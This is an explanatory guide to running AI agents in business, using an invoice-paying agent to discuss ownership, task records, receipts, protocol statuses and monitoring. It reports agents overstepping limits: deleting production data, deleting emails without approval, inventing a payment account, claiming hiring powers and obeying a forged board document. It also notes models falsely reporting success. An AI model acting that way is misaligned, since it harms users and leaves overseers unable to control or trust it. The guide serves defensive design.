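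It is also unclear why the agent acted as it did. Some of the details come from the explanation it wrote afterward, which The Verge advises readers to treat with caution. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. That is reasonable, but PocketOS had also left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and the company apparently didn't know what the token could do.

Whatever the answers to these questions, the token's permissions were clearly too broad. If the token had worked only for domains, the model could have made the same bad decision and received an error message. The invoice agent's credential should likewise allow it to request payments and do nothing else in the payment system, and the files it can read should contain no other credentials. A company can test this by logging in as the agent and trying to change a supplier's bank details.

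### When the owner leaves or the users disagree

A long-lived agent may well outlast its owner's time in the job. If Marsh leaves and nobody replaces her as owner, the agent still runs whenever an invoice arrives. Its questions go to a closed mailbox, its quarterly reviews stop, and its payment credential still works. Routine invoices still go through, so the problem may stay hidden until a supplier raises a dispute. A nightly script can catch it earlier by comparing the list of agents' owners with the staff directory and reporting any owner who isn't listed there.

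Microsoft advises companies to plan for a sponsor's departure. It also allows a group to be the sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's rights. A group avoids a gap when one person leaves, but each member can assume that another is paying attention. It works better if the group has the rights and one member is named as accountable. Microsoft also offers automated workflows that update sponsors and deactivate agents. Even so, Simform points out that in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, no role is responsible by default for deleting abandoned agents.

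Under Marsh's job description, payments stop when the agent's owner leaves, but the agent keeps receiving and checking invoices. Brandt, the deputy, takes over its open questions until the company names a new owner. Deactivating the agent the day its owner leaves would leave the invoices it holds unprocessed.

An agent that serves several people may get conflicting instructions. A buyer may want to delay a payment to put pressure on a supplier, while the finance manager wants to pay early for a discount. Without a rule, the agent may do what the last person asked. The job description should therefore specify who decides what. Here the buyer decides whether the goods were acceptable, the finance manager decides when to pay, and Marsh decides anything not clearly assigned to either of them.

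Users may also have different permissions. A junior buyer who cannot open another department's contracts might ask the agent to summarize one. IMDA concedes that current identity systems, which usually assume a single user, handle this badly. The safest rule is that the agent shows each person only what they could open without it.

Ownership gets harder to assign as an agent takes on more kinds of work. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM, gave Aquino the example of an agent that explains parental leave, calculates what an employee is entitled to, suggests a plan and files the request. If the agent makes a mistake, responsibility might fall to human resources, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. The company needs to choose an owner before a mistake happens, or divide the work among agents with narrower jobs.

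### What changed in Anthropic's shop

Project Vend, the vending business that Osmani cited for its odd lapses of coherence, also tested roles and procedures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in 2025, when a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran the shop alone. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

Claudius found suppliers competently but ran the shop badly and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

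Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and added a customer database, better web search and a display of what each item had cost. It also added two other agents to work with Claudius, a chief executive named Seymour Cash and a maker of custom merchandise named Clothius. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic counts procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Clothius also did well. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

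The supervising agent, Cash, was much less useful. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved about eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. That is a good reason not to have a second copy of the invoice agent's model approve the agent's payments.

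Both agents were also easily confused about who had authority over them. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no power to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the chief executive's name, it believed an unsupported claim about the votes and announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agents. According to the newspaper's account, quoted on Hacker News, Cash believed a forged board document suspending its approval powers, and everything in the shop became free. The invoice agent could receive an email saying that Marsh has left and naming a new owner, so Marsh's name should be in a record that the agent can read but not edit.

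Project Vend shows that these failures happen and that a supervising agent can miss them. Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and roles in overlapping stages, so it is unclear how much each remedy contributed. Although the business spread to three cities, Anthropic reports no comparison with a shop left unchanged. Margins also improved partly because employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. The models are now more than a year old, and current ones may make fewer of these mistakes. A person still checked every purchase, so the experiment offers little evidence about agents that can spend money unsupervised.

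### Official guidance on responsibility

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and expanded it in May. It is guidance rather than law. It holds the organization that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee the agent, accountable for what the agent does. IMDA suggests dividing responsibility by role: senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. If an outside company supplies the agent, the contract should cover security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the buyer should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

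*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems, meaning organizations that use them in their work. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in their workplace. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

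These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems, but an EU amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) compares the old and new dates. Standalone systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions, now have until December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices has moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, though the amending law puts most machinery under separate rules. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates cover deployers as well as providers.

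The high-risk rules will generally apply to a system already in use on those dates only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent started in 2026 might therefore stay outside the rules for years. If its company then replaced the model or gave the agent new powers, the company would have to decide whether that was a significant change.

The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, since it pays companies for goods and does not make decisions about people's jobs, schooling or credit. Marsh should still put that reasoning in writing. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that many teams have opinions on whether a system is high-risk but no approved decision. Deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use their AI systems, even when those systems are not high-risk. For Marsh,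 that would include making sure the finance manager knows how the agent tends to fail.

### Whether calling it a worker lets people off

Critics can fairly object that describing an agent as a worker gives people someone else to blame. Crane titled the post about PocketOS *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* and followed it with the line "It Confessed in Writing." This wording treats the agent as a guilty employee and draws attention away from whoever created the token, left it in the file, and designed a system that deleted backups without confirmation.

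Some evidence suggests that the label changes behavior. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor, which found that managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. A finance manager who thinks of the invoice agent as a reliable colleague may likewise approve its requests without checking them carefully. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, rejects the idea that an agent can share responsibility and calls the human "the only accountable entity."

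Rossi is right about accountability, but comparing an agent to a worker is still useful for deciding its duties and limits. The company can make that comparison and still hold people accountable for the agent's mistakes. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the incident report should not give "the agent made an error" as the cause. It should describe what the agent did and name the people who set its permissions, approved the payment and were responsible for monitoring the agent.

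Naming an owner can also unfairly shift blame onto someone who had no real control. Marsh's name might appear on the form while the IT department controls the agent and a vendor changes its model without telling her. The EU's requirement that overseers have authority and support is a sensible test, even for systems the Act does not cover. IAPP notes that companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough. Better proof would be that Marsh can pause the agent without anyone's permission, sees its results every week, and has time in her schedule to read them.

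## Recording the state of the work

Marsh can answer for the agent's work only if she can check the status of each invoice. The agent needs the same information whenever it starts with an empty context window. Both can get it from the task record, which should also keep each invoice's history. An ordinary database table with one row per invoice is enough, as long as it is stored outside the model's context and the harness controls what is written to it.

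### Fields and statuses

Every row needs an identifier that stays the same however often the invoice arrives. If the harness numbered the emails instead, a supplier who sent an unpaid invoice again would create a second task, and possibly a second payment. Combining the supplier's account number with the invoice number works better, because the second email then matches the existing row.

The holder is whoever has to finish the task. The agent is still the holder while it waits for an approval, so the manager should be identified in the next step, for example "finance manager to approve $12,400." A well-written next step lets a new run continue without rereading the history.

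Prerequisites are the conditions that must be met before the agent takes a step. The agent may send a payment request only if the finance manager has approved the exact amount and either the invoice matches the order or the buyer has accepted the difference. It may notify the supplier only when it has a payment number, which serves as a receipt, meaning evidence from an outside system that an action took effect.

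The row also needs the invoice's due date and a deadline for someone to look again if nothing has happened. The harness keeps the history by adding a line at every change and never editing the old ones.

The status tells the next run which actions are open to it. Seven statuses cover most invoices, plus two for those that end early:

| Status | Meaning | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | The agent is comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery record | The agent finds a match or a difference |
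| With the buyer | The buyer holds the invoice and has to settle a difference | The buyer gives it back or rejects it |
| Awaiting approval | The agent holds the invoice and the finance manager has to decide | The manager approves or refuses |
| Approved | The agent may send one payment request | The harness records that it is about to send the request |
| Payment unconfirmed | The agent has tried to pay and has no payment number | The payment system's records show a payment, or show that there is none |
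| Paid | A payment number exists, but the supplier has no notice | The mail system accepts the notice |
| Finished, returned or withdrawn | Nobody has anything left to do | Nothing |

The status "payment unconfirmed" is easy to leave out of a record. If the only options are "approved" and "paid", neither accurately describes an invoice whose payment request timed out, as happened on Day 8.

The harness should refuse any change of status that the table does not allow. An invoice that is with the buyer, for example, cannot go straight to payment, whatever the model concludes from an email. The $12,400 invoice moves through the record like this:

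| When | Event | New status | Holder | Receipt stored | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:10 a.m. | The invoice arrives | Checking | Agent | ID of the email | Compare it with the order |
| Day 1, 9:13 a.m. | The agent finds $1,150 of freight that is not on the order | With the buyer | Buyer | ID of the message to the buyer | Buyer to settle the freight charge by Day 5 |
| Day 4, 2:00 p.m. | The buyer gives the invoice back | Checking | Agent | Buyer's reply, with proof of the freight request | Check the total again |
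| Day 4, 2:02 p.m. | The total is correct | Awaiting approval | Agent | ID of the approval request | Manager to decide by Monday afternoon |
| Day 8, 11:30 a.m. | The manager approves | Approved | Agent | Approval, with the manager's name, the amount and the time | Send the payment request |
| Day 8, 11:31 a.m. | The agent is about to send the request | Payment unconfirmed | Agent | None yet | Look for the payment on Day 9 |
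| Day 9, 9:00 a.m. | The payment system's records show one payment | Paid | Agent | Payment number | Send the notice |
| Day 9, 9:02 a.m. | The mail system accepts the notice | Finished | Nobody | ID of the notice | None |

### Receipts as the test of completion

The harness fills in the receipt column by copying the payment number from the payment system's response. The model never enters the number, because models sometimes report success falsely. A statement from the agent such as "I have paid the invoice" should not change the record.

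In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) say that status is "derived, never asserted," meaning that software works it out from the facts. They define the state of a task as *G* = (*V*, *E*, *σ*, *α*), where *V* is the set of steps, *E* records which steps require which others, *σ* gives each step a status, and *α* lists the finished steps that the user has expressly told the agent to repeat. Software marks a step as cancelled if the user has cancelled it and as done if a valid receipt for it exists. Otherwise, the step is blocked if any prerequisite is unfinished and to do if none is.

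Under these rules, the task of paying the invoice is "blocked" until the manager's approval is in the record, "to do" after that, and "done" once the payment number arrives. The definition has no status for an attempt whose result is unknown. The researchers didn't need one because their tools never failed, but a company that makes real payments does.

A receipt proves only what the issuing system can observe. The mail system's ID for the notice shows that the system accepted the message, but the supplier may never read it. A payment number shows that the payment system accepted a request, but the amount could be wrong. The harness should therefore store the amount and account with the number and compare them with what the manager approved. No outside system can issue a receipt for the freight charge, so the best evidence is the colleague's original request and the buyer's reply, which may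 be wrong if the buyer was careless.

### Keeping the record apart from the conversation

An agent also accumulates a history of conversations with buyers, suppliers and managers. This history helps with questions such as how a supplier prefers to receive notices, and losing some of it in a summary does little harm. Permissions and unfinished obligations need to be recorded separately, so that they aren't lost when the history is summarized.

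In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting messages from an email inbox without permission, according to posts on X by its user, Summer Yue, a Meta researcher who works on AI alignment. Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for approval before acting. That had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the harness summarized the older part of the conversation, and Yue says the instruction was lost in the process. Yue could not stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

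Yue's own diagnosis is that the agent lost the instruction, which fits the drift that Osmani describes in repeated summaries. Whatever the exact cause, the harness could have stored "no deletions without approval" as a setting and checked it before every deletion. It would then have blocked unapproved deletions even if the agent forgot the instruction.

### Task statuses in two protocols

A company whose agent works with outside software will also encounter statuses defined by two outside protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A2A, which Google released in April 2025, standardizes how one agent delegates work to another, while MCP standardizes how an agent uses a tool (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). MCP's tasks let a slow tool return a task number immediately and the result later. They began as an experiment in November 2025 and became an official extension in July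 2026 (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*).

| Situation | A2A status | MCP status |
|---|---|---|
| The task exists but work has not begun | Submitted | Working |
| Work is under way | Working | Working |
| A person has to supply information | Input required | Input required |
| A person has to give permission | Auth required | Input required |
| The work succeeded | Completed | Completed |
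| The tool ran and reported an error | Failed, if the error ended the task | Completed |
| The agent declines the task | Rejected | None |
| The client called the task off | Canceled | Cancelled, if the server stopped in time |
| A person has taken the task over | None | None |

The most dangerous status for the invoice agent to record is "completed" from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Tasks* specification reserves "failed" for protocol errors, so a task is marked "completed" even when the payment tool returns "account closed." A harness that copied the status would record the invoice as paid. Documentation for an earlier version of MCP's C# software kit counts the same error as a failure, so the meaning can also change with an upgrade. Requiring a payment number before marking an invoice as paid avoids both problems.

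Cancellation needs similar care because an MCP server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but does not have to stop the work, so the task may still finish. If the finance manager withdraws an approval while a payment is in progress, the acknowledgment does not show that the payment was stopped.

A2A distinguishes between asking for information and asking for permission. The A2A specification uses the "auth required" status for human approval before a destructive action, as well as for login problems. If one agent is working for another, the agent it works for can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that A2A does not define the scope of an approval, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Under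 A2A's current draft, entering the status authorizes nothing by itself, and an approval does not automatically cover later messages about the same task. The invoice's row should therefore include the payee, amount and account that the manager approved, not just the word "approved."

In MCP, each question carries a key that the server may not reuse during the same task, and the answer has to carry the same key. If the agent asks the buyer on Monday whether the freight charge is valid and on Wednesday whether the supplier has changed banks, a late "yes" with Monday's key cannot count as an answer to Wednesday's question.

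Both protocols keep tasks separate from conversation. A2A gives a task and the surrounding conversation different identifiers. It also forbids software from relying on messages to deliver critical information, because a client that loses its connection can miss messages. A finished task cannot restart. A2A's *Life of a Task* explains that any follow-up becomes a new task in the same conversation, so the record of the first stays fixed. An accounts department could sensibly follow the same rule. If a supplier disputes a payment, the agent would open a new task linked to the old invoice and leave the completed payment task unchanged.

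Neither protocol can replace the company's own record, because their standard task fields don't include a human holder, prerequisites or a due date. MCP gives each task a time limit, but this is how long the server must keep the task before it may delete it. The July revision removed the command for listing tasks, so an agent that loses a task's number can't ask the server which tasks are open. The agent should therefore save the number in the invoice's row as soon as it gets it.

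### How strongly the record should bind the agent

An agent can do the wrong thing even with an accurate record in front of it. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave a model a purchasing project of, say, ten steps, some of which depended on others, and had a scripted user direct the work over 44 turns. The user asked for steps out of order and changed the plan halfway through, cancelling one step. As traps, the user twice asked for a step that was not ready and twice mentioned a finished step in words that resembled a new request. The user also made one real request to redo a step.

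To carry out a step, the model had to write a line with that step's code and the number of the current work order, which served as the receipt. An episode counted as a success only if the model carried out every step it should have, exactly once, and nothing else. The researchers kept the projects and the models the same and varied how the state reached the model:

- With the transcript alone, the model had to work out the state from the conversation.
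- The checklist added an exact, current list of every step's status to each message.
- Directives told the model what the state implied for the current request, for instance that a step was already done and it should not redo it.
- Enforcement added a gate to the directives, so that software refused any action the state ruled out.

The table shows the share of 128 ten-step episodes that succeeded. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.6-35B are open models, and "reasoning" means the model thought through each turn before replying.

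| How the state reached the model | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The score in the bottom row is high partly by design. A program that tried to carry out every request would score 0.99 with the same gate, so the score mostly measures whether the gate's state was right. The gap between directives and enforcement also depends on the scoring. When the researchers stopped counting codes that the model only cited while refusing a request, the gap was no longer statistically significant for the larger model.

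The checklist's poor results are more surprising, so the researchers replayed the turns where the user mentioned a finished step. With only the transcript, the larger model repeated the step in 21% of replies. In a separate replay, 42 of the 52 replies that repeated the step never mentioned that it was done. The model had confirmed that the prerequisites were met and gone ahead without checking whether anyone still needed the step. Adding the checklist to the user's message cut the repeat rate to 10%, while putting it in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) made no difference. A directive in the user's message cut the rate to 1%.

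When a supplier resends a paid invoice, a note directly beside the new email, such as "Paid on Day 9, payment number on file, do not pay," will probably prevent a second payment better than a list of all invoices at the top of the context. The payment tool should also refuse a second request to pay the same invoice.

Models were better at following a record they had written themselves. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of episodes when it kept its own unchecked ledger, against 55% with the accurate checklist. It still repeated finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes, so the ledger can help the model but is not reliable enough to base payments on. The model succeeded in at most 2% of episodes when its only record, apart from the plan and the last two exchanges, was a memory system that retrieved relevant pieces of the past conversation. It failed mostly because it skipped steps.

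Reasoning and clearer instructions each narrowed the gaps considerably. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, reasoned at each turn and had only the transcript to work from. It succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes when its instructions did not say that each step should happen only once, and in all 32 when they did. Newer models may therefore need less help than these results suggest. A gate is still worth adding for payments, though, because the loss it can prevent outweighs the effort of adding it.

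The gate also helped more on some kinds of work than on others. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54. It did not help Qwen3.6-35B, which already rarely attempted forbidden changes.

On PM-Bench, the model has to notice from ordinary text when it is time to act. The gate there relied on a model's judgment, and it lowered scores. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when it saw the record without a gate and 0.70 to 0.72 with gates. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.55 with a gate that enforced the judgment, compared with 0.63 with the transcript alone. That gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

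Even in the purchasing test, the gate needed a model to decide which step a request referred to. When the researchers reworded the requests, that model got about 2% of them wrong. Because one error spoiled an episode, enforcement fell from 1.00 to 0.78 and directives from 0.92 to 0.58, while the checklist barely changed. A gate on the invoice agent should therefore compare only what software can match exactly, such as invoice numbers, amounts and account numbers. Either the buyer or the model, with the record in view, should decide whether an email saying "that matter is settled now" refers to the freight charge.

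The study used only single conversations with a cooperative scripted user. It left out deadlines, budgets and work that spans several sessions, so it offers no direct evidence about cases like an invoice that waits four days for a manager.

### Wrong records

Enforcement makes an accurate record more important. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gate's state, an average of 0.8 errors per episode reduced the success rate from 0.98 to 0.72, and 1.9 errors reduced it to 0.41. Every episode in which a step was falsely marked as done failed.

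A record that was correct when written can mislead an agent once it is out of date. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 sessions of coding agents with real users and found 40 probable cases in which an agent kept acting on old information after evidence had contradicted it. It then tested the effect on 150 coding tasks. The agent got 80.7% of the tasks right and took no unsafe actions when its records were correct, but with one wrong record it got 38.7% right and acted unsafely in 42.7%. In one example, the agent had a stored note that a branch of the code was unprotected, and it tried to overwrite the branch after it had become protected.

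Deleting the bad record was not enough. Unsafe actions fell to 9.3%, but the agent got only 45.3% of the tasks right because it now lacked information it needed. StateWise tries to correct the record before the agent acts, and the same procedure would work for a payment:

1. The agent proposes to pay $12,400 into the account stored for the supplier.
2. The software removes or changes one stored record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed payment changes, it depends on that record.
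3. The software checks each such record against a current source without changing anything. Here it would look up the account on the supplier list. If only a person can know the answer, it asks that person about the specific point.
4. It corrects a wrong record, keeps the old value and the evidence, and has the agent plan once more.
5. A final check compares the new proposal with the corrected records and the agent's permissions. If anything remains unresolved, the agent stops.

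When one record was wrong, StateWise got 93.3% of the tasks right and took no unsafe actions. The ordinary agent got fewer right even with correct records, so the extra checks and questions probably helped with more than handling wrong records.

Asking for approval before each action also prevented unsafe actions in the test, but the agent got only 36.0% of the tasks right. Refusing an action leaves the wrong record in place and the agent without a better plan. Reminding the agent to look up current information worked little better. In a second set of 150 tasks, the reminded agent looked it up 105 times and got 42.0% of the tasks right, compared with 88.7% with StateWise. The corrections also lasted. In sequences of four tasks where only the stored records carried over, agents with StateWise got 92.7% of the later tasks right, compared with 1.0% for agents left with the wrong record.

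Peng and colleagues planted one error at a time and simulated the developers who answered questions. Real records may contain several interacting errors, and real people may answer vaguely or not at all. The method also needs a trustworthy source to check against. If a fraudster has already changed the account on the supplier list, the check will confirm the wrong account. The method requires extra model calls because the agent has to plan again for every suspect record, so it makes more sense before sending a payment than before sending a reminder.

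### The costs of explicit state

A record becomes outdated when someone acts without updating it. For example, if a buyer pays a supplier with a company card, the invoice may stay at "awaiting approval" until the manager approves it and the agent pays it again. A nightly script that compares open invoices with all the company's payments can catch this if it can read the card statements. When an invoice's status doesn't match the outside payment records, those records are usually right about whether money moved, but a person should check before the script changes anything.

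Rules can be wrong too, and a gate applies a wrong rule every time. In ten sets of tests with Qwen3-235B, Zhang and colleagues counted 68 steps that the model should have carried out with the gate in place but did not. In 35 of them, the gate had misread the plan and blocked a step that was ready. Refusals can also go unnoticed. In one set of tests with the smaller model, 70 of 86 refused actions looked to the user like finished work, because the model received the refusal only on the next turn. When the model received it immediately, none of the 89 refused actions looked finished. The payment tool should therefore return a refusal and its reason immediately. Marsh also needs a way to override a mistaken rule, and the history should record each override.

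The record also has to be updated when the job changes. Suppose the company decides that payments above $10,000 now need two approvals, and our invoice already has one and is about to be paid. If the harness applies the new rule at once, the invoice has to return to "awaiting approval," and someone has to tell the second manager why it is there. If the harness applies the rule only to new invoices, it has to store which version of the rules each row follows. Either choice can work, but someone has to make it for every open invoice before the new rule takes effect.

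Each additional status multiplies such decisions. A status is worth adding if it changes who has to act or what the agent may do next, as "payment unconfirmed" does. "Awaiting approval, reminder sent" changes neither, so it can be a line in the history instead. An agent that only summarizes the week's complaints may need no statuses, since a file of notes is enough and repeating a summary costs only a few cents.

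## Showing operators what the agents are doing

An operator who suspects that an agent is about to pay the wrong supplier has no time to query a database. The operator should be able to tell from one screen, within about a minute, what each agent is working on, who holds each task, what the task is waiting for and since when, what the agent has changed, and what it will do next.

The task record already contains the answers. At 10:00 a.m. on Day 5, the morning after the agent asked for approval, the operator would see this for the $12,400 invoice:

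| Question | Fields in the task record | Answer on Day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent working on? | Identifier and status | The $12,400 invoice, awaiting approval |
| Who holds the task? | Holder | The agent |
| What is it waiting for, and since when? | Next step, and the time of the last change of status | The finance manager's decision, since Thursday at 2:02 p.m. |
| What has the agent changed? | Receipts | It has sent a message to the buyer and an approval request. It has paid nothing. |
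| What will it do next? | Next step, prerequisites and deadline for another look | Pay $12,400 if the manager approves that amount, or send a reminder on Monday afternoon |

The time an item entered its current state is easy to leave off a display and often matters most, because "awaiting approval" looks the same after ten minutes as after three weeks. Nobody can read 200 open invoices in a minute, so the screen should list overdue invoices first, then those with an unconfirmed payment, and give only a count of the rest.

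Receipts can miss some of what an agent has changed, because they cover only the actions its designers planned for. An agent with a web browser can also fill in a form on a site they didn't anticipate. The harness should therefore log every request that could change something outside the company, and the display should highlight any that don't belong to a task.

### Why transcripts are too slow

A transcript contains the full text of one run. The example invoice took four runs, so the operator would have to open four transcripts, none of which covers the roughly eight days the invoice spent waiting. Transcripts also mix what the agent did with what the model wrote about it. Server logs are a more reliable record of what happened, but a line showing that a program sent a request at 11:31 doesn't identify the invoice or the person who approved it.

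Searching transcripts after the fact is slow and can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Weeks later, while assembling files for an outside evaluator, staff found a set of transcripts they had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The test settings would not have helped with the first search because they were at fault, but a log of outside connections recorded by the network would have made it much simpler.

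Transcripts are still the best evidence of why an agent did something, if people can find the right one. In a post on The Typical Set, Rémi Louf, chief executive of the software company dottxt, suggests that every event in the log should store a pointer to the event that caused it. Someone who asks three weeks later why a payment went out can then follow the pointers back from the payment to the approval, the buyer's reply and the original email, and open only the transcripts of those runs.

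### The issue tracker as a control board

Many companies already have a suitable display in their issue tracker, the software where a team lists its tasks as tickets. A tracker such as Linear or Jira shows each ticket's status and assignee, usually on a board with one column per status.

*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) explains how OpenAI turned its tracker into a control board for coding agents. OpenAI's engineers had been running several sessions of its coding agent, Codex, at once. Most could comfortably manage three to five before they began to forget which session was doing what. *Building Symphony*, published on frantic.im by one of the system's makers, puts the limit at about half a dozen tasks over several hours, even for the best engineers.

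The Symphony system checks the ticket board every 30 seconds by default. It starts an agent for each open ticket that isn't waiting on another, up to ten agents at once. Each ticket has its own folder, which persists between runs, and people review the results instead of watching the sessions. On some teams, merged code changes rose by 500% in the first three weeks. That figure doesn't measure quality, and the engineers were also trying more speculative ideas because each attempt now took so little effort.

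Symphony's scheduler reads the board but normally leaves the agents to update it, so a ticket can be under "Done" just because a model judged the work finished. The scheduler separately records which agents are running, which tickets are due for a retry, and when each agent was last active. The specification makes displaying this data optional, but operators need to see it alongside the board because a ticket marked "in progress" may have no agent working on it.

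Red Hat, the enterprise software company, built a board for its Jira tickets that also starts the agents' work. Each column has its own agent and instructions. One agent finds new tickets, a second decides whether a ticket has enough detail, and a third fills in what is missing from the code repositories. Each session works from the ticket's column and notes. Red Hat says the pipeline handles dozens of tickets a week and has cut sorting time from hours to minutes.

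Red Hat's board is separate from Jira, and the two get out of sync as people close or reassign tickets outside the pipeline. A scheduled check looks for stale work and for mismatches, such as a ticket that is done in Jira but still being sorted on the board. The accounts department avoids some of these mismatches if its board is only a view of the task record. Even then, people will drag cards between columns, and the harness should treat each drag as a request to change the status. If a buyer drags an invoice to "paid" and no payment number exists, the harness should return the card to its previous column.

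The Red Hat pipeline also had trouble with crashes. A sorting session switches off its own schedule as its last step, so if it crashes before then, the schedule starts another session on the same ticket. Red Hat considered sturdier designs, including a separate lock manager, but notes that they add complexity.

### Heartbeats and leases

A lease is one such design, and Louf recommends it for any system with more than one agent at work. A worker (one running copy of the agent's program) claims a task for a few minutes and renews the claim by sending heartbeats, which are regular signals that it is still running. If the heartbeats stop, the lease lapses and another worker can take the task. Red Hat and OpenClaw use "heartbeat" differently, to mean a scheduled check.

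Suppose a lease lasts five minutes from the latest heartbeat, workers send a heartbeat every minute, and idle workers check the queue every 30 seconds:

| Time | Event | Lease lapses at |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 p.m. | Worker A claims an invoice and starts checking it | 2:05:00 |
| 2:01:00, 2:02:00 and 2:03:00 | A sends heartbeats | 2:08:00, after the third |
| 2:03:20 | A's server fails | 2:08:00 |
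| 2:08:00 | The lease lapses, and the invoice returns to the queue | |
| 2:08:10 | Worker B claims the invoice and continues from its recorded status | 2:13:10 |

The invoice has no worker for 4 minutes and 50 seconds, and with these settings the gap can't be much longer than five and a half minutes. A shorter lease would shorten the gap, but B would be more likely to take over from a worker that is only slow.

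Suppose A's server is still running but has lost its network connection until 2:10. A then continues processing the invoice even though B has claimed it. To prevent this, the harness can number the claims. A has claim 1, and once B has claim 2, the task record rejects any update that carries claim 1. The harness should also check the claim just before each payment request. A request that A sent moments before losing the lease can still arrive late, so the payment system needs its own protection against duplicates.

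The invoice must also keep its status when it returns to the queue. If agent A fails after sending a payment request, agent B sees that the invoice is marked "payment unconfirmed" and looks for the payment before doing anything else.

Leases cover only active runs. While the finance manager decides, from Thursday to Monday, no worker is running or sending heartbeats, but the agent still holds the invoice. A display that treated missing heartbeats as failure would raise an alarm for every invoice awaiting approval. Symphony works without leases because a single scheduler starts and monitors all the agents. The scheduler keeps its claims in memory and, after a restart, uses the board and the ticket folders to work out what to do.

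### Tasks that stop moving

A heartbeat shows that a program is running, but the model inside it may still be stuck. Symphony therefore measures the time since the agent's last event, such as a message or a completed turn. If five minutes pass without an event, it stops the agent and schedules a retry. Teams can change this limit, and may need to if a tool regularly takes longer than five minutes to respond.

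For waits between runs, each status needs its own limit. These would suit the invoice agent:

| Status | Limit | When the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 15 minutes | The operator looks at the run |
| With the buyer | 4 days | The agent reminds the buyer |
| Awaiting approval | 2 working days | The agent reminds the manager |
| Approved | 10 minutes | The operator finds out why the agent has sent no payment request |
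| Payment unconfirmed | 1 day | The operator checks the payment system |
| Paid | 1 hour | The operator finds out why the supplier has no notice |

The limits are minutes when software does the next step and days when a person does. An ordinary script should check them, so that a stuck agent isn't responsible for reporting itself. mottaviani-dev's *Orchestrator Tick Loop Lifecycle*, which documents one developer's project, describes a harsher rule that expires a ticket's "needs revision" label after too long. That may be fine for code that someone will review again. But an invoice should never move forward just because time ran out, since the company could then pay something nobody had approved.

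An agent can also keep working without making progress. For example, the invoice agent might search for a delivery record under a mistyped order number, find nothing, and try again 40 times. The operator would still see regular heartbeats and recent events, as with the Bernstein agent that kept posting about being idle. To catch this, the harness can end the run and alert the operator when the agent calls the same tool with the same inputs and gets the same result three times in one run. Deliberate repeated checks, such as looking for a payment every hour, need an exception.

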